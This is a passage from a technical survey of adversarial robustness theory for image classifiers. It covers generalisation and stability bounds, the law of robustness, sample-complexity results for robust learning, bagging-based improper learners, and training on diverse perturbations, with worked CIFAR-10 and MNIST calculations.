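An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of sixty billion is vacuous. Since the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, bringing the CIFAR-10 value below 1 with the same weights and margin would take about $10^{26}$ images. The ordinary bounds are vacuous too, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that norm-based bounds are far too large in practice. They are this large mainly because they include a product over layers. If each of 19 layers can stretch a vector threefold, the product allows for stretching by a factor of over a billion, although the network may not stretch any actual image nearly that much.

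A vacuous bound could still be useful if it tracked the gap, but these bounds do so only partly. On each dataset the robust bound is larger than the ordinary one, and both bounds increase from MNIST to CIFAR-100, as the gaps do. However, the ratio of the robust gap to the ordinary gap falls from 8.6 on MNIST to 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while the ratio of the bounds rises from 2.4 to 49. The bounds can also rank gaps incorrectly across datasets. The bound for ordinary training on CIFAR-100 is nearly six times the bound for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, yet the measured gap is less than half as large. A later section compares how well different measures track the gap over many more models.

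### What makes the robust gap larger

With pixel values up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, replacing $B$ by $B+\varepsilon$ raises the complexity term by about 3%. This increase is too small to explain the measured robust gap on CIFAR-10, which is more than five times the ordinary gap. If the formulas are a guide at all, the cause must be the weight norms and margins, which training determines.

Xiao and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 88 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained networks consistently had a larger product of weight norms, divided by the margin, than ordinarily trained ones. They suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images, so adversarial training produces large weights, which generalise poorly. When they strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the norms fell and generalisation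 improved, but the networks fitted the training data less well, and at a weight decay of $10^{-2}$ training failed altogether. These results are consistent with their suggestion, though weight decay changes more about training than the norms. Rice and colleagues had earlier found that such penalties did no better than early stopping.

They separated the possible causes by measuring both gaps on both types of VGG-19 network, again on CIFAR-10.

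| Training | Ordinary gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 26.34% | 58.90% |

The zero again reflects failure on every attacked image. Larger weight norms could explain why adversarial training raises the ordinary gap from 10.45% to 26.34%, but they cannot explain the difference between 26.34% and 58.90%, because both come from the same network with the same weights.

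Xiao and colleagues attribute that step to the part of the bound that does not depend on training. In their covering-number bound for robust loss, this part contains the network's width $h$, which is missing from the ordinary bound they use for comparison. The inference is weak because both formulas are upper bounds reached by different proofs, and the extra $h$ may exist only because one proof is less efficient. In their 2023 paper, Xiao and colleagues argue that such mismatches between robust and ordinary bounds are mathematical artefacts, and the PAC-Bayes bound they give there has no extra factor of width.

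The margin is a better candidate. The ordinary bound uses margins on unaltered images, and the robust bound uses margins on attacked images, which lie closer to the decision boundary. The complexity term is inversely proportional to the margin, so if attacked margins were a little under half as large as clean ones, the formula would reproduce the ratio between 26.34% and 58.90%. The bound would then be consistent with the data but would hardly explain them, because we would still need to know why the network keeps its wide margins on clean test images more often than its narrow margins on attacked ones.

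### Stability bounds and the length of training

All the bounds so far hold for any classifier in a class, however the learner found it, so they cannot directly describe how robust test error gets worse as training continues. Stability bounds can describe this because they depend on the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the trained classifier's loss on any input by at most a small amount. That amount also limits the expected sample gap, since a classifier that hardly depends on any one training example cannot do much better on the training examples than on new ones.

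To see how an attack affects stability, imagine two training runs on datasets that differ in a single example. Both take $T$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$, and each step uses one randomly chosen example. Suppose that the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, that its gradient has length at most $G$, and that moving the input a distance $t$ changes this gradient by at most $\beta t$. In ordinary training, when both runs draw the same example, a small enough step does not push them further apart. In adversarial training, each run computes its own worst perturbation of that example. The two perturbed inputs may lie up to $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the gradients can differ by an extra $2\beta\varepsilon$, and the runs separate by up to $2\alpha\beta\varepsilon$. About once in $n$ steps they draw the example on which the datasets differ, and then they separate by up to $2\alpha G$. Adding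 up the steps and multiplying by $G$ to convert distance into loss gives

$$\text{expected sample gap} \;\le\; 2\alpha T G\Big(\beta\varepsilon + \frac{G}{n}\Big).$$

The bound now allows the gap to grow with every step. The second term also appears in ordinary training and disappears as the sample grows. The first comes from the attack and does not contain $n$, so more data cannot reduce it. The bound thus gives a reason for early stopping that is specific to adversarial training.

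The stability bound assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. Xiao and colleagues note that the published stability analyses of adversarial training concern general classes of functions and do not use the structure of neural networks. The bound also gets the timing of robust overfitting wrong. It grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. In the main experiment of Rice and colleagues, 95% of that sum had accumulated before the first cut in the learning rate, but the 8-point rise in robust test error came after the cut. The bound captures the direction of the effect but cannot represent whatever the network starts to do when the learning rate falls.

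### The law of robustness

The bounds above are upper limits, so they do not show that a gap must exist. The law of robustness partly addresses this by linking a close fit to noisy training data with a lack of smoothness. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a model which fits noisy data closely with a modest $L$ needs on the order of $nD$ parameters, which would be about 150 million for CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, as is the case for high-dimensional Gaussian and similar distributions. Wu and colleagues later dropped this assumption and showed that for arbitrary bounded data $L$ must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/D}$.

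Bubeck and Sellke had left open how the law relates to robust generalisation. More and colleagues connect the two for functions with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, squared loss and Euclidean perturbations of radius $\rho$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in the labels, which no function can predict, and let $\hat R_0$ be the ordinary training loss. Within the ball, the output of an $L$-Lipschitz function moves by at most $L\rho$, so its robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho)^2$. Its robust loss on new data is at least $\sigma^2$. Hence

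$$\text{robust gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

For example, with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, a training loss of 0.04 and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least $0.25 - 0.09 = 0.16$. A function must have a robust gap if it has memorised some of the noise and is smooth enough to stay close to the memorised labels throughout each ball. The inequality does not guarantee a gap for less smooth functions, but only because their robust training loss may also be high.

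As shown earlier, such a gap requires a rich class of robust losses. More and colleagues then bound that richness from above. The highest and lowest values that an $L$-Lipschitz function takes in the ball around $x$ are themselves $L$-Lipschitz functions of $x$, and the worst squared loss in the ball occurs at one of these two values. The complexity of the robust losses is therefore at most twice that of the ordinary losses, whatever the radius $\rho$. The complexity of $L$-Lipschitz functions falls roughly as $L\,n^{-1/D}$, so $L$ must grow as $n^{1/D}$ to keep the complexity above a fixed level, which is the same order as in the law for ordinary loss.

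This rate has no practical effect for images. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $D = 3072$, $n^{1/D}$ is 1.0035, and doubling it would require $2^{3072}$ times as many examples. Data that vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels might obey a stronger law, but a theorem for arbitrary distributions cannot assume such structure. More and colleagues also examine a smaller class, limited to functions whose squared robust loss has expectation at most $r$. These functions are closer to trained networks, and for them the required $L$ does depend on the perturbation radius, and on a term of order $\sqrt{r/n}$.

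## Why minimising robust training error can fail, and what bagging changes

The uniform-convergence bounds of the previous section are upper limits on the sample gap, so they don't determine how many examples robust learning needs. Lower bounds show that it can need far more than ordinary learning does, and that on some classes RERM fails however many examples it receives. A majority vote among several RERM classifiers succeeds on those same classes.

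### A data model in which robustness needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) derives the $\sqrt D$ requirement mentioned earlier from a task simple enough to analyse almost completely. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is $x = y\theta + \sigma g$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt D$ and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. The two classes are round clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The noise level $\sigma$ is a small constant times $D^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions it is much larger than a typical coordinate of $\theta$, which has size 1. The label is therefore hard to predict from a single coordinate but can be predicted reliably from all $D$ together.

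For ordinary learning, one example is enough. The linear classifier with weight vector $w = y_1x_1$ has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%. Under attack, however, the noise in $w$ becomes expensive. As in the linear calculation of the previous section, an attacker in the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If $w$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples, each coordinate carries noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. While this noise dominates, $\|w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,D\sigma/\sqrt n$. The average margin without an attack is $D$, so

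$$\text{average attacked margin} \approx D\Big(1 - 0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon\sigma}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

This is positive only if $n$ exceeds $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt D$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a sample of this order reduces the robust error to 1% for radii between $\tfrac14 D^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$.

They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt D/\log D$, the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/D)$, about the same as giving every input the same label. This is because so few examples give little information about $\theta$. The best estimate of $\theta$ is the sample average multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, so with few examples all its coordinates are small. If they are all below $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate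 from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given only the $n$ examples, the shifted positive and negative inputs then have the same distribution, so these two perturbations, one per class, work against every classifier learned from them.

For inputs the size of an image, robust learning needs fewer extra examples than $\sqrt D$ suggests. Take $D = 3072$, coordinates of $\theta$ equal to $\pm1$, $\sigma = 4.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$. A Gaussian approximation gives the one-example classifier an ordinary error of about 0.5% and a robust error of about 42%, but four examples bring the robust error below 1%. The number of examples rises only fourfold, although $\sqrt D$ is about 55, because the requirement also contains the factor $\varepsilon^2 = 1/16$. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with dimension. At a fixed radius, a hundredfold increase in dimension raises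 the number of examples needed for robust learning about tenfold, while ordinary learning still needs one.

The increase also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues considered a second model, in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with a class pattern slightly more often than not. One example again suffices for ordinary learning, and robust *linear* classifiers still need on the order of $\sqrt D$ examples, up to a logarithm. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate by its sign undoes every perturbation smaller than 1, so it can learn robustly from one example. Consistent with this, a thresholding layer in their experiments greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

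### A class on which RERM fails at every sample size

More data solves the problem in the Gaussian model, but Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a case where it does not. They assumed that some classifier in the given class has zero robust error (the realisable case). A learner is *proper* if it always outputs a classifier from that class, as RERM does. In ordinary learning, if the class has finite VC dimension, any classifier in it that fits a large enough sample is accurate on new data. But for robust learning, they found a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation map for which every proper learner fails.

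To build it, take $m$ inputs whose $\varepsilon$-balls do not overlap, all with the correct label $+1$. For every subset $B$ of these inputs, define a classifier $h_B$ that outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one point in the ball of each input in $B$. No two classifiers share an exceptional point. With $m = 3$ there are 8 classifiers and 12 exceptional points.

The VC dimension of this class is at most 1. To fit two points under every labelling, the class would need one classifier that outputs $-1$ at both and another that outputs $-1$ at only one of them, but at most one classifier outputs $-1$ at any given point. An attacker can fool $h_B$ on exactly the inputs in $B$, and every subset of the $m$ inputs occurs as some $B$, so the robust errors show all $2^m$ patterns on these inputs. Their VC dimension is therefore at least $m$, which can be as large as we like. Each ball contains $2^{m-1}$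 exceptional points, so $m$ grows only logarithmically with their number, in line with the $\log k$ bound for finite perturbation sets.

One construction that defeats every proper learner starts with $3m$ inputs and keeps only the classifiers that fail on exactly $m$ of them. The data come from $2m$ of the inputs, and the learner does not know which. With $m = 100$, there are 300 inputs, 200 of which can occur, and the learner receives 100 examples. Any classifier it picks fails on 100 inputs. It can pick one that fails on none of its sample, but it cannot tell which of the unseen inputs can occur, and at least half of them can. On average, the classifier therefore fails on at least 50 of the 200 possible inputs, a robust error of at least 25%. So for some choice of the 200 inputs, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even when the robust training error is zero. Montasser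 and colleagues then combined one such class for every $m$ into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, on which no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

These classifiers are contrived, since a real network does not change its output at isolated points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any natural class, such as the networks of a given architecture, has the same problem. The result rules out any general guarantee for RERM based on VC dimension alone, but it does not show that adversarial training fails for this reason.

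The construction also suggests a remedy, which is to take the majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class. An exceptional point belongs to only one classifier, so the other two outvote that classifier there. The vote is therefore $+1$ everywhere and has no robust errors. The majority-vote classifier lies outside the class, because every member of the class fails on $m$ inputs.

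### The older bound for learners outside the class

Montasser and colleagues showed that an *improper* learner, one that may output a classifier outside the class, succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map. In the realisable case, it reaches robust error $\eta$ with probability $1-\delta$ from a sample of size

$$n = O\Big(\frac{d\,d^*}{\eta}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\eta} + \frac1\eta\log\frac1\delta\Big).$$

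The dual VC dimension $d^*$ swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers that can produce every possible combination of labels as the input varies. For linear classifiers $d^*$ is proportional to $d$, but in general it can reach $2^{d+1}-1$. With $d = 10$ this is 2,047, and the product $d\,d^*$ is 20,470. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) still described the required sample size as sometimes exponential in the VC dimension.

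The learner runs RERM on small groups of about $d$ training examples and combines the results by boosting, which repeatedly shifts weight to the points that the current classifiers get wrong. The resulting vote is correct on every permitted version of every training example. About $d^*$ of its classifiers, chosen at random, are enough to preserve this, so about $d\,d^*$ training examples determine the final predictor. A predictor that depends on so few examples and is right on all the others is unlikely to be wrong on new ones. However, the procedure is computationally infeasible because it needs on the order of $n^d$ calls to RERM, which is about $6\times10^{47}$ for $d = 10$ and $n = 60{,}000$.

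### Bagging and the attacker's choice

Two preprints from 2026 removed $d^*$ from the sample size. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and a month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that

$$n = O\Big(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}\Big)$$

examples are enough in the realisable case, for every perturbation map. Ordinary learning already needs this many in the worst case, so only the constant could still improve. For finite perturbation sets, the factor $\log k$ disappears as well.

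Both results use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same kind of classifier on many random resamples of the data and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. Montasser's algorithm repeatedly picks a random length $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ training examples, and runs RERM on them. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability one half, and their idealised vote includes the RERM classifier trained on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the training data.

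Voting helps because it restricts the attacker. Let $f_A$ be the RERM classifier trained on a random sample $A$. The expected robust error of a single such classifier is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\sup_{z\in S(x)} \mathbf 1\{f_A(z)\neq y\}\Big],$$

where the attacker may choose a different $z$ for each $f_A$. On the class with exceptional points this can stay above a constant however large the samples are. For the vote, the supremum and the average over $A$ change places:

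$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in S(x)} \Pr_{A}\big(f_A(z)\neq y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker must now use the same $z$ against all the classifiers, and the vote fails only if that $z$ fools at least half of them.

Montasser showed that this second quantity is at most of order $d/n$, up to a logarithm. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the point of $S(x)$ that the largest share of the classifiers get wrong. Since $\varphi$ depends on the data distribution and the training method but not on any particular sample, we can treat it as a fixed function. Predicting $y$ from $\varphi(x)$ is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$. For each training example, an RERM classifier is correct on all of $S(x)$ and hence at $\varphi(x)$, so it has zero training error in this problem. The classical theory then gives the bound, which does not depend on the size or shape of $S(x)$.

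### At most 60d mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate with a counting argument. Take $n$ training examples that some classifier in the class fits with no robust errors. For each example $i$, form the vote over all subsets of the other examples and attack it on example $i$. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which the attack succeeds, and for each of these fix a point $z_i$ in $S(x_i)$ that the vote misclassifies.

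The first step is to count errors. Half of the $2^n$ subsets omit example $i$, and at least half of those produce a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. At least a quarter of all subsets are therefore wrong at each $z_i$, so the classifiers are wrong at an average of at least $q/4$ of the $q$ points. Since no classifier is wrong at more than $q$ points, at least $1/16$ of the subsets must produce a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more. If fewer did, the average would be below $\frac{1}{16}q + \frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac q5 = \frac q4$.

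The next step counts patterns of errors. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ patterns of right and wrong answers on the $q$ points, provided $q \ge d$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^n/\big(16(eq/d)^d\big)$ different subsets. But a classifier trained on example $i$ is always right at $z_i$. Every subset behind this pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and there are at most $2^{n-q/5}$ such subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

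$$2^{q/5} \le 16\Big(\frac{eq}{d}\Big)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$, while the right side grows only as a power of $q$. The inequality fails for all $q \ge 60d$, so there are at most $60d$ mistakes, regardless of the sample size or perturbation map. The constant 60 is larger than necessary, since for $d = 10$ the inequality already fails at $q = 350$.

A new example is statistically no different from one left out of the sample, so the expected robust error of the vote, trained on $n-1$ examples, is at most $60d/n$. With $d = 10$ and $n = 60{,}000$, there are at most 600 mistakes and the bound is 1%. With $d = 10^6$, the bound is above 100%, and therefore vacuous, for any sample smaller than 60 million. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound is below 100% only if $d$ is below about 833. Neural networks with millions of weights have a far larger $d$, so this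 bound is vacuous for them too.

To turn the average into a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, both preprints combine votes trained on initial segments of the data of different lengths, which increases the constant. Hanneke and Shaeiri also cover the agnostic case, in which no classifier in the class need be perfectly robust. There they average the classifiers' outputs and use held-out data to choose the share of positive votes required for a positive prediction. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robust error of their predictor is at most

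$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for a constant $C$. Montasser's agnostic bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

### The cost of the vote

Training a classifier on each of $2^n$ subsets is infeasible, so a practical version must draw some at random. The sampled vote has to be close to the full vote at every possible input simultaneously, including the ones an attacker would look for. This is again uniform convergence, but with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged, and it takes on the order of $d^*$ RERM calls. The dual VC dimension therefore affects the amount of computation instead of the sample size. For a class with $d = 10$ and $d^* = 2047$, that means thousands of RERM runs. These can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting depends on the one before.

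Montasser proved that a learner that can access the class only through RERM may need at least $d^*$ calls to it. For every $d$ there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ on which any such learner that makes at most $d^*-1$ calls has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the sample size. With so few classifiers, there are always two inputs that have different correct labels but get the same label as each other from every classifier, so the learner can only guess which one is positive. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

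The vote also lies outside the class, which matters if a developer needs a single network of a given size. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe when a member of the class can replace the vote. If, for some $k$, every vote has a member of the class that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than one in $k$ voters dissent, using that member multiplies the main term of the sample size by about $k\log k$. The class with exceptional points has no such $k$, because a large vote can be $+1$ everywhere with almost no voters dissenting at any point, yet no member of the class is $+1$ everywhere.

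A more serious practical limitation is that adversarial training only approximates RERM. The counting argument requires each classifier to be correct on the whole of $S(x_i)$ for every example in its subset. In the benchmark results quoted earlier, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD failed on a quarter of its training images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wider network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set under attack, but PGD can miss errors. If a classifier is wrong at $z_i$ despite training on example $i$, the subsets behind a pattern need not omit the same examples, and the second count fails. The agnostic bound allows training errors, but only as many as the best classifier in the class would make. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

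The new results also improve on earlier bounds for *tolerant* robust learning, which is an easier task. The attacker may move an input by a distance $r$, but the learner only has to match the best classifier against attacks of radius $(1+\alpha)r$. The best earlier sample size was of order $d\,\big(\log d + D\log(1+1/\alpha)\big)/\eta$, apart from the term for $\delta$. For $D = 3072$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the second term in the bracket is about 7,400. Montasser's bound replaces the bracket with a constant and needs no tolerance. Even with tolerance, proper learning remains impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1.

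### Why the lower and upper bounds do not conflict

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase sample complexity, while Schmidt and colleagues proved that it can increase it by a factor of about $\sqrt D$. The statements are compatible because they concern different distributions. Linear classifiers like those in the Gaussian model have VC dimension $D$, and for a fixed target error they require the following numbers of examples.

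| Data distribution | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | order $D$ | order $D$ |
| Gaussian model | 1 | order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt D$, up to a logarithm |

On the worst distribution, ordinary learning already needs so many examples that the attack multiplies the number by at most a constant. The Gaussian model is an easy distribution for ordinary learning, so an attack can make it much harder and the $\sqrt D$ requirement is still well below $D$. For $D = 3072$ and a target of 1%, the $60d/n$ bound requires about 18 million examples, whereas four were enough in the Gaussian calculation above. (The two clouds overlap slightly, so strictly the agnostic bound applies.) Ordinary networks generalise from far fewer images than worst-case theory requires, so image data may well resemble the Gaussian model in this respect. The worst-case result therefore does not rule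 out that robust learning on images needs many more examples than ordinary learning.

Bagging depends on variety among predictors rather than perturbations. Every run of RERM searches the same set $S(x)$ for a given example $x$, and the classifiers differ only because they train on different examples. This is enough to keep most of them from failing at the same point. But the learner must know $S$ to run RERM, and the guarantee covers only attacks from $S$.

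## Training on diverse perturbations within one perturbation set

Bagging varies the training examples, whereas other methods vary the perturbations. The attacker's set $S(x)$ stays the same, but the developer trains on a varied selection of its members instead of the single one that PGD returns. Researchers have argued that this reduces the attack gap, because several perturbations cover $S(x)$ more thoroughly than one. Some also argue that it reduces the sample gap.

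### The claim that diversity improves generalisation

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the argument about the sample gap in *Perturbation diversity certificates robust generalization*. They point out that each PGD step raises the loss for the correct label, which pushes the image towards another class. The perturbed training images therefore crowd near the decision boundary, and the network overfits to this uneven collection. *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally* (2021) had already given the same explanation, and added that PGD ignores how images relate to one another because it perturbs each one separately. Qian and colleagues instead generate perturbations that are both adversarial and diverse, to make the distribution of training data more even. Their main theoretical claim is a proof that promoting diversity "can lead to a better robust generalization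 bound".

The abstract mentions this theorem but omits its assumptions, its measure of diversity and the size of the improvement, so the claim is hard to evaluate. "Diverse" could mean far apart in pixels or far apart in the network's features, and these would give quite different theorems. Even if the upper bound on the error is lower, the error itself may be unchanged.

Qian and colleagues report that their method generalised better than PGD training and Feature Scattering on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The attacks named in the abstract are PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. AutoAttack is not among them, and this omission matters especially for the comparison with Feature Scattering.

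*Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* describes an attack that perturbs a whole batch of images at once, without using their labels. The attack chooses the perturbations that maximise the optimal transport distance between the network's features for the clean images and those for the perturbed images. This is the smallest total distance over all ways of matching the two sets of features. The network then trains on the perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy. The paper reports 60.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 36.6% when they ran AutoAttack on the published network. In the same evaluation, the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.0% robust accuracy. Beating Feature Scattering under PGD is therefore weak evidence of low true robust error, because much of the baseline's apparent robustness came from testing it with a weak attack.

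*Improving Robust Generalization with Diverging Spanned Latent Space* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares the network's features for every pair of examples, once on clean images and once on attacked ones. It reports that penalising the difference between these two tables of similarities gives a tighter upper bound on the error. Each full table would have 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the algorithm works indirectly, by spreading out the features of adversarial examples from different images. It therefore does not require several perturbations of the same image.

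Crowding near the decision boundary need not be harmful in itself. For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation in an $\ell_\infty$ ball is the same vector for every image of a class, so the perturbations within a class have no diversity, but training on them still minimises the exact robust loss. For any classifier, once training uses the worst member of $S(x)$, adding milder members leaves the maximum unchanged. Diversity can therefore improve on exact adversarial training only by changing the training objective, for instance by replacing the maximum over $S(x)$ with an average. When the attack is inexact, diversity may also help by finding harmful perturbations that a single run of PGD misses.

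### Covering the set with samples

The second possibility has a short rigorous argument behind it. Suppose that the developer samples $N$ members $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $S(x)$, and that no point of $S(x)$ lies farther than $r$ from the nearest sample. Suppose also that the loss $\ell$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the input. The worst point of $S(x)$ has a sample within distance $r$, and the loss at that sample is lower by at most $Lr$. Therefore

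$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x') \;\le\; \max_{j \le N} \ell(x_j) + Lr.$$

The covering radius $r$ measures how diverse the samples are. Spreading the same number of samples more evenly reduces $r$, which provably tightens the bound on how much loss the samples have missed. Samples that crowd together leave a large part of the set unexplored, so $r$ stays high.

The benefit becomes very expensive in high dimensions. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. The points within $r$ of one sample fill a cube with sides $2r$, so $N$ samples can cover the set only if $N(2r)^D \ge (2\varepsilon)^D$, or

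$$N \ge \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^D.$$

For $r = \varepsilon/2$ this is $2^D$, which a regular grid achieves. With $N$ samples, $r$ is at least $\varepsilon N^{-1/D}$. The unaltered image alone gives $r = \varepsilon$, since every permitted copy lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. For a CIFAR-10 image, a million samples can reduce $r$ to $0.996\,\varepsilon$ at best. If the loss could rise by 2 between the centre and the edge of the ball, so that $L\varepsilon = 2$, those samples could lower the allowance $Lr$ only from 2 to 1.99.

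Covering works much better when $S(x)$ has few dimensions. If the attacker may only rotate the image by up to 30 degrees either way, 61 copies at one-degree steps put every rotation within half a degree of a sample. Covering also works when the loss depends on few directions. If the loss depends on only 10 pixel values, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ samples are enough for $r = \varepsilon/2$, even if the image has 3,072 coordinates. But the developer would have to know which 10 values matter, or the samples would have to cover all 3,072 coordinates.

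### One corner of a cube

Random sampling can fail even when the worst perturbation is easy to find. Take a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$, with every weight different from zero. The worst perturbation, which moves every coordinate against the sign of its weight, is one particular corner of the cube. The cube has $2^D$ corners, so a random corner is the right one with probability $2^{-D}$. To hit it with 90% probability, the number of draws must be

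$$N = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1 - 2^{-D})} \approx 2.3 \times 2^D.$$

(The approximation holds for large $D$.) A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation in any dimension. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is a negative multiple of $yw$, so its signs match those of the worst perturbation, and one FGSM step of length $\varepsilon$ reaches it.

| Dimension $D$ | Samples needed for $r = \varepsilon/2$ | Smallest possible $r$ with a million samples | Random corners for a 90% chance of the worst one | Gradient steps |
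|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $0.001\,\varepsilon$ | about 8 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | $0.50\,\varepsilon$ | 2.4 million | 1 |
| 3,072 | $6 \times 10^{924}$ | $0.996\,\varepsilon$ | $1.3 \times 10^{925}$ | 1 |

Missing the worst corner matters because few others are nearly as bad. A random corner changes the margin by a sum of terms $\pm\varepsilon|w_i|$ with random signs, which has mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The worst corner lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If all the weights have the same size, this is $\sqrt D$ times the standard deviation, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. The most damaging of a million random corners then lowers the margin by only about 9% as much as the worst corner does.

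Neural networks respond to random noise in a similar way to linear models. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Training Data Perturbations on Neural Network Robustness* found that training on Gaussian noise made a model more robust to Gaussian noise but not to adversarial attacks, whereas adversarial training significantly improved resistance to attacks. Diverse perturbations are therefore likely to help only if training also searches for perturbations with high loss.

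### Learning a distribution of perturbations

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) combined the two in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. They addressed the attack gap and explicitly left other perturbation sets aside. For each image $x_i$, their method finds a probability distribution $p_i$ over $S(x_i)$ and trains on samples from it instead of on one perturbed copy.

The obvious objective would be to choose the distribution with the highest expected loss. But an average cannot exceed a maximum, so the best choice puts all its probability on the worst point, and the method turns back into ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues therefore add the entropy $H(p_i)$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is:

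$$\min_\theta \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_i}\big[L(\theta, x', y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i)\Big\}.$$

A larger weight $\lambda$ penalises a concentrated $p_i$ more heavily. If $p_i$ may be any density on $S(x_i)$, the best one is proportional to $\exp(L(\theta, x', y_i)/\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the points with the highest loss. When $\lambda$ is very large, the distribution is nearly uniform and the network trains on randomly perturbed inputs.

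This trade-off is harder to balance in high dimensions because the worst points may occupy a tiny part of the set. Suppose the loss is 2 on a fraction $2^{-D}$ of $S(x)$ and 0 elsewhere. The best distribution gives the high-loss part at least half of its probability only if $2^{-D}e^{2/\lambda}$ is at least about 1, which means $\lambda \le 2/(D \ln 2)$. This limit is 0.14 for $D = 20$ and 0.0009 for $D = 3072$. With a larger $\lambda$, the entropy term spreads the distribution so widely that most training samples miss the perturbations that fool the network. Real losses usually rise gradually towards their maximum, so this example is harsher than practice.

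In the simplest version, each coordinate of the perturbation is $\varepsilon\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is a Gaussian variable with its own mean and standard deviation. Every sample stays inside the ball because $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Gradient ascent adjusts the means and standard deviations for each image, using $k$ random samples per step, which makes training about $k$ times slower than with PGD. To save time, a second version trains another network to produce the means and standard deviations directly from the image. A third version feeds random noise into such a network, which outputs a perturbation. This allows more flexible distributions, but their entropy has no formula, so Dong and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. Earlier, *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, 2019) trained a classifier against a generator that refines its attacks over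 several rounds with random input, and reported better robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with generators that produce a single fixed attack.

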